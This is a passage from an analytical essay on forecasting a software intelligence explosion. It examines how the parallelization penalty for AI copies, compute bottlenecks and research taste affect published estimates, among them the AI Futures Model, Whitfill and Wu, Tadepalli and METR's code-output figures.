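If copies act like added speed, all three estimates imply accelerating progress. If copies lose more from working in parallel than people do, two of the three estimates fall below 1, the threshold for acceleration. The choice of λ therefore matters about as much as the choice among the published estimates, though the estimates have received far more attention.

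The middle row shows what this would mean in years. An r of 1.2 with λ = 0.5 implies a β of about 0.42. If efficiency initially grows at 100% a year, it becomes infinite after 12 years at λ = 0.5 and after 1.7 years at λ = 1. At λ = 0.3, growth slows gradually. The rate takes more than eight years to halve, and by then efficiency has risen 380-fold. After the first year, efficiency has risen 2.6-fold at λ = 0.3, 2.8-fold at 0.5 and 4.5-fold at 1. The speed reading would soon be visible in such data, but the difference between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5 would be very hard to detect.

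The correction also depends on λ for human researchers. Sequeira and Neves found an average of around 0.2 rather than 0.5. If that is right, copies with a λ of 0.3 lose less than people do, and an r of 1.2 rises to 1.8 instead of falling to 0.72. Forecasters would therefore need a better estimate for human researchers even if they had measured λ perfectly on AI teams.

With the AI values measured so far, the outlook depends on group size. The estimates for small teams, roughly 0.3 to 1, are consistent with almost any outcome in the table. The estimates for going from ten agents to 100 were only 0.1 to 0.4. If those applied to much larger groups, Davidson and Houlden's median would drop to between 0.24 and 0.96, and progress would slow. But those lower estimates come from early coordination methods, and there is no reason to expect companies to keep using them with a million copies.

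A company might also avoid the penalty by running fewer, faster copies. Trading many copies for a single faster one, as Steinhardt describes, is equivalent to λ = 2/3. This would raise the three estimates to 1.1, 1.6 and 2.5, all above 1, even if the copies could not cooperate at all. Once copies could not be made any faster, adding more would bring back the ordinary penalty.

### A model that separates coding from taste

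The research equation treats researchers as interchangeable units of effort. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, divides researchers' work into coding and research taste in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Coding determines how quickly a company can carry out experiments, and taste determines how much it learns from each one.

The model first combines coding labour, L, with the computing power available for experiments, C:

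X = (a C^(0.65ρ) + (1−a) L^(λρ))^(1/ρ)

X is the number of experiments the company can complete in a given time. The parallelization penalty λ is about 0.5 and applies only to coding labour. Computing power has its own exponent of 0.65, and the weight a sets how much each input counts. The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. The developers' median for ρ is −0.155. Any value below zero makes the inputs complements, so a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve.

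The model then multiplies X by research taste, T, to get the pace of progress:

dA/dt = T X A^(1−β)

A researcher of median taste counts as 1, and the best in a thousand as 3.7. The company's T is the average taste of all its researchers. As AI improves, it replaces any humans with worse taste, which raises the average. But once copies of a single AI do all the research, the average is the taste of one copy, so adding more copies doesn't raise T.

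This rules out the quality reading by assumption. A forecaster who accepted that reading would have to let T grow with the number of copies. If a group of copies could choose experiments better than any single member by one standard deviation of taste among human researchers, the model implies that research would go about 50% faster with the same computing power. The evidence on correlated judgment suggests that such gains would soon run out as the group grew, so the assumption is reasonable for very similar copies, but less so for a group that can propose many different experiments and test them with few resources.

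In an online discussion, a commenter doubted that an average is right even for people, since the best researchers set directions for everyone else. One of the model's developers replied that they had considered replacing the average, but a faithful version would need to track how much computing power each researcher gets. The commenter also suggested that superhuman AI researchers might coordinate better than people, which would lower the penalties on labour, computing power or both. The developer agreed that the model should ideally have different penalties for AI and human labour. The value of 0.5 is therefore a simplification carried over from human researchers, and the developers do not defend it as an estimate for copies.

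It also has little influence on the model's fastest takeoffs. These usually rely on what the developers call a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capability arrive sooner than the last. This happens if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective computing power, a condition that doesn't depend on λ or the number of copies. With median values, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so there is no taste-only singularity, but one occurs in 38% of simulations.

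Coding labour matters most before this stage, when it speeds up building an AI with superhuman taste. The AI Futures Project expects further coding automation to matter less and less after that, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The project criticises Davidson and Houlden for expressing all progress as extra parallel workers, a "much less natural unit" than research taste. The criticism is fair for a takeoff that depends on AI getting better at research, but it would be less fair if most of the gains came from running today's kind of researcher more cheaply.

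In 2026 the developers updated the model to simulate the training run needed before a software improvement produces a better AI model, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. One forecaster raised the value for the best human taste from 3.7 to 4 and expected AI taste to improve slightly faster. Another set a six-month minimum on a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen in order. The model now represents serial depth a little better, but the announced changes did not include a separate parallelization penalty for AI, so it still treats cooperation between copies as it did before.

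### How scarce computing power limits the gain

The model's equation for experiments shows how much a higher λ would help when the stock of chips is fixed. The only missing number is the weight a, which determines how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour. The developers are very uncertain about that limit and give a range of 2 to 201 times the present pace. The table uses 20, the geometric midpoint of the range, which makes a about 0.63. It assumes that research taste stays the same.

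| Increase in coding labour | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1 without a compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.6 times the pace | 2.1 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 10,000 times | 2.4 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 10,000 |
| 1 million times | 3.5 | 6.1 | 13 | 1 million |

Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 with a million times as much labour would make progress a thousand times as fast if compute were unlimited, but only about twice as fast with the compute limit. Perfect cooperation gets the company closer to the ceiling of 20 but can't raise it. Doubling research taste would double every number in the first three columns.

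These results depend heavily on ρ and on the ceiling. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates the ceiling for several values of ρ, giving labour and computing power equal weight. At ρ = −0.4, a value that Epoch AI took from a study of American manufacturing, research could never go more than about 6 times as fast as today. The ceiling is 32 times today's speed at ρ = −0.2 and about 102 times at ρ = −0.15, and there is no ceiling when ρ is zero.

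Davidson thinks economists' estimates of ρ, which range from −1.2 to −0.15, exaggerate the bottleneck for AI research. They come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers more able or quicker to think. A factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment or stopping a bad one early. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0.

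Within that range, the limit makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson concludes that computing power probably won't prevent the early stages of an explosion but may well stop the later ones. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The point about extrapolation is strong, but it counts against any precise value of ρ, including one close to zero.

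In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. Companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee if the two are good substitutes, but only a little more if they are complements.

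They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, and a value below 1 means they are complements. (Since σ = 1/(1−ρ), the AI Futures Project's median ρ corresponds to a σ of about 0.87.) The condition for an explosion in their model takes three forms depending on σ, so σ determines how much λ matters. In these conditions, γ is the weight on computing power.

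| Researchers and computing power are | Condition for an explosion | What a higher λ does |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | λ > β | Counts in full |
| In between (σ = 1) | (1−γ)λ > β | Counts in proportion to the weight on labour |
| Complements (σ < 1) | β < 0 | Nothing |

If computing power and research labor are complements, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Human researchers alone could then cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So even a million copies that worked perfectly as a single researcher would not produce an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. In the middle case, with equal weights, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 only makes up for the loss from holding computing power fixed.

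Their two estimates disagree. When they counted research computing power directly, σ was 2.58, so researchers and chips are good substitutes. They then counted experiments close in size to the company's largest models, since bigger models may need bigger experiments, and σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which one input can't replace the other at all.

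The data can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and every year. This is a bigger problem for the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. They also had to estimate many wages, and their employee counts include people who do no research. But if the first model were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the first estimate so much. Both results are too weak to support a forecast, but they show that the usual arguments about λ depend on an assumed answer to this question.

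A commenter pointed out that effective computing power may grow even when the number of chips doesn't. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies and twice as many experiments. If both inputs double, useful effort doubles no matter how poorly one replaces the other, and the condition returns to λ > β. Whitfill and Wu accepted this for their first version, as long as the same improvements reduce the computing power needed for both experiments and copies. The argument doesn't apply to their second version, where the models under test grow as fast as efficiency improves.

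Davidson makes a similar argument and adds historical evidence. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near that size has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. Smaller experiments were evidently enough for much of this progress, though they may not be enough for discoveries whose benefits appear only at large scale.

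The forecast also depends on where a model applies the penalty. In the AI Futures Model, λ reduces the value of coders but not of experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it reduces the value of the whole research effort, because two teams that repeat each other's work also waste chips on the same experiments. In that model, coordination could help even when computing power is the scarce input. If a third of a company's experiments are duplicates, as they were among the isolated agents in AutoScientists, ending the duplication would give it 50% more useful experiments from the same chips. That gain would happen only once, unless duplication would otherwise have kept getting worse.

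The stock of chips may keep growing during a takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with eight and lets computing power grow throughout. The model's exponent on labour lies between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast. The choice of exponent has only a modest effect on the forecast date, though, because chips and automation both increase quickly.

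In this simpler model, neither the number of copies nor how well they cooperate on the automated tasks has any effect. The model assumes, to be conservative, that AI never takes over the last few tasks, so the humans who do them are always the bottleneck. As AI automates a larger share of tasks, f, the same people concentrate on what remains, and labour on each remaining task grows in proportion to 1/(1−f). The forecast of near-complete automation around 2032 therefore doesn't depend on copies acting as one researcher.

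### Tasks that extra copies cannot do

All of these models except the last let a company make up for weak researchers by adding more of them. Karthik Tadepalli objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard research equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and thinks it equally implausible that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a much stronger one.

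In his model, where humans have to do the research tasks that AI can't, progress in AI technology, A, does two things. It makes AI more efficient, so that a chip does more work on the tasks AI can already perform, and it makes AI more capable, which means that the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks. If a 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%, a software intelligence explosion requires both

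λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

where σ now applies to different research tasks instead of researchers and chips.

If only the efficiency condition holds, the company's AI labour keeps growing, but the tasks that AI can't do limit progress. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do almost everything, but a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, and the smaller one eventually determines growth.

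Tadepalli estimates r for efficiency and for capability from recent trends. The computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance fell at a continuous rate of about 92% a year, while research staff grew at about 86%, so r for efficiency is 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete. Based on his estimate of how research is divided between short and long tasks, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time that length doubles. About half of the growth in task length comes from software. These estimates give an r for capability of 3.45, far above the threshold.

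Both estimates are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, the efficiency condition held in 56%, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose the ranges, and the data are noisy and describe past AI development. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations.

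The model keeps λ fixed, so it assumes that future research will duplicate as much work as past research did. A different λ for copies would multiply both baseline values by the same factor. If people have a λ of 0.5 and copies have a λ of 1, the values become 2.1 and 6.9. If copies have a λ of 0.3, they become 0.64 and 2.1, and the value for efficiency falls below the threshold for an explosion. Efficiency is so close to the threshold at the baseline that a drop in λ from 0.5 to 0.46 would prevent an explosion.

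The effect on the simulations would be just as large. If the efficiency estimate follows a lognormal distribution, which fits its published interval well, doubling λ would raise the share of simulations that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 96%, and both conditions would hold in more than nine out of ten. Lowering λ to 0.3 would reduce the share that meet the efficiency condition to about 16%, and an explosion could occur in at most that many. These figures apply the new λ to the whole research organisation, although humans still do some of the work. Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion. A reliable λ for copies might remove a similar amount, but his ranking doesn't include it.

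His objection to weak researchers is also only partly built into the model. Within each task that AI can do, enough adequate results are worth as much as one better result, so enough poor copies still equal one good one. The set of tasks that AI can do depends only on the technology. If a group of copies could solve a problem that no single copy could, as on the quality reading, adding copies would raise capability as well as the amount of work, which the model doesn't allow for. It also treats superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency and leaves out computing power for experiments.

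### From extra output to faster research

All these forecasts need some way to convert AI's output into faster progress. Two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* said in a July note for METR (2026) that this conversion is the most uncertain link in the feedback loop. They list many possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and abilities that help only with particular algorithms. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

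Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR roughly estimated what this might mean for research, in a note whose assumptions some colleagues dispute. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula implies that each researcher achieves about 2.8 times as much (8^0.5).

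This result depends little on how well extra code can replace other work, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9 for a wide range of assumptions. If code replaces other work badly, people would have produced eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which leaves them plenty of time for everything else. If code replaces other work well, people would have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output.

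Counting lines of code is a bigger problem. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may ask for code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for this would bring the gain per researcher down to around 2, while Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

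Faster researchers don't speed up progress in proportion, because they still need chips. Kwa uses a suggestion from Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If each researcher achieves 2.8 times as much, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require each researcher to achieve 3.5 times as much. By this formula, eight times as much code has produced less than twice the progress. This may be why Anthropic could report the increase in code and still say in April that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress.

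Kwa's figure is for the same number of people, each working faster, so it includes no parallelization penalty. Doubling a company's pace by adding copies, with no more computing power for experiments, would take 3.5 times as many researchers if extra copies help as much as extra speed (λ = 1), about 12 times as many at λ = 0.5, and about 66 times as many at λ = 0.3. All three are small numbers for a company that can run millions of copies. Under the same formula, going ten times as fast would take about 66 times as many researchers at λ = 1, more than 4,000 times as many at λ = 0.5, and over a million times as many at λ = 0.3.
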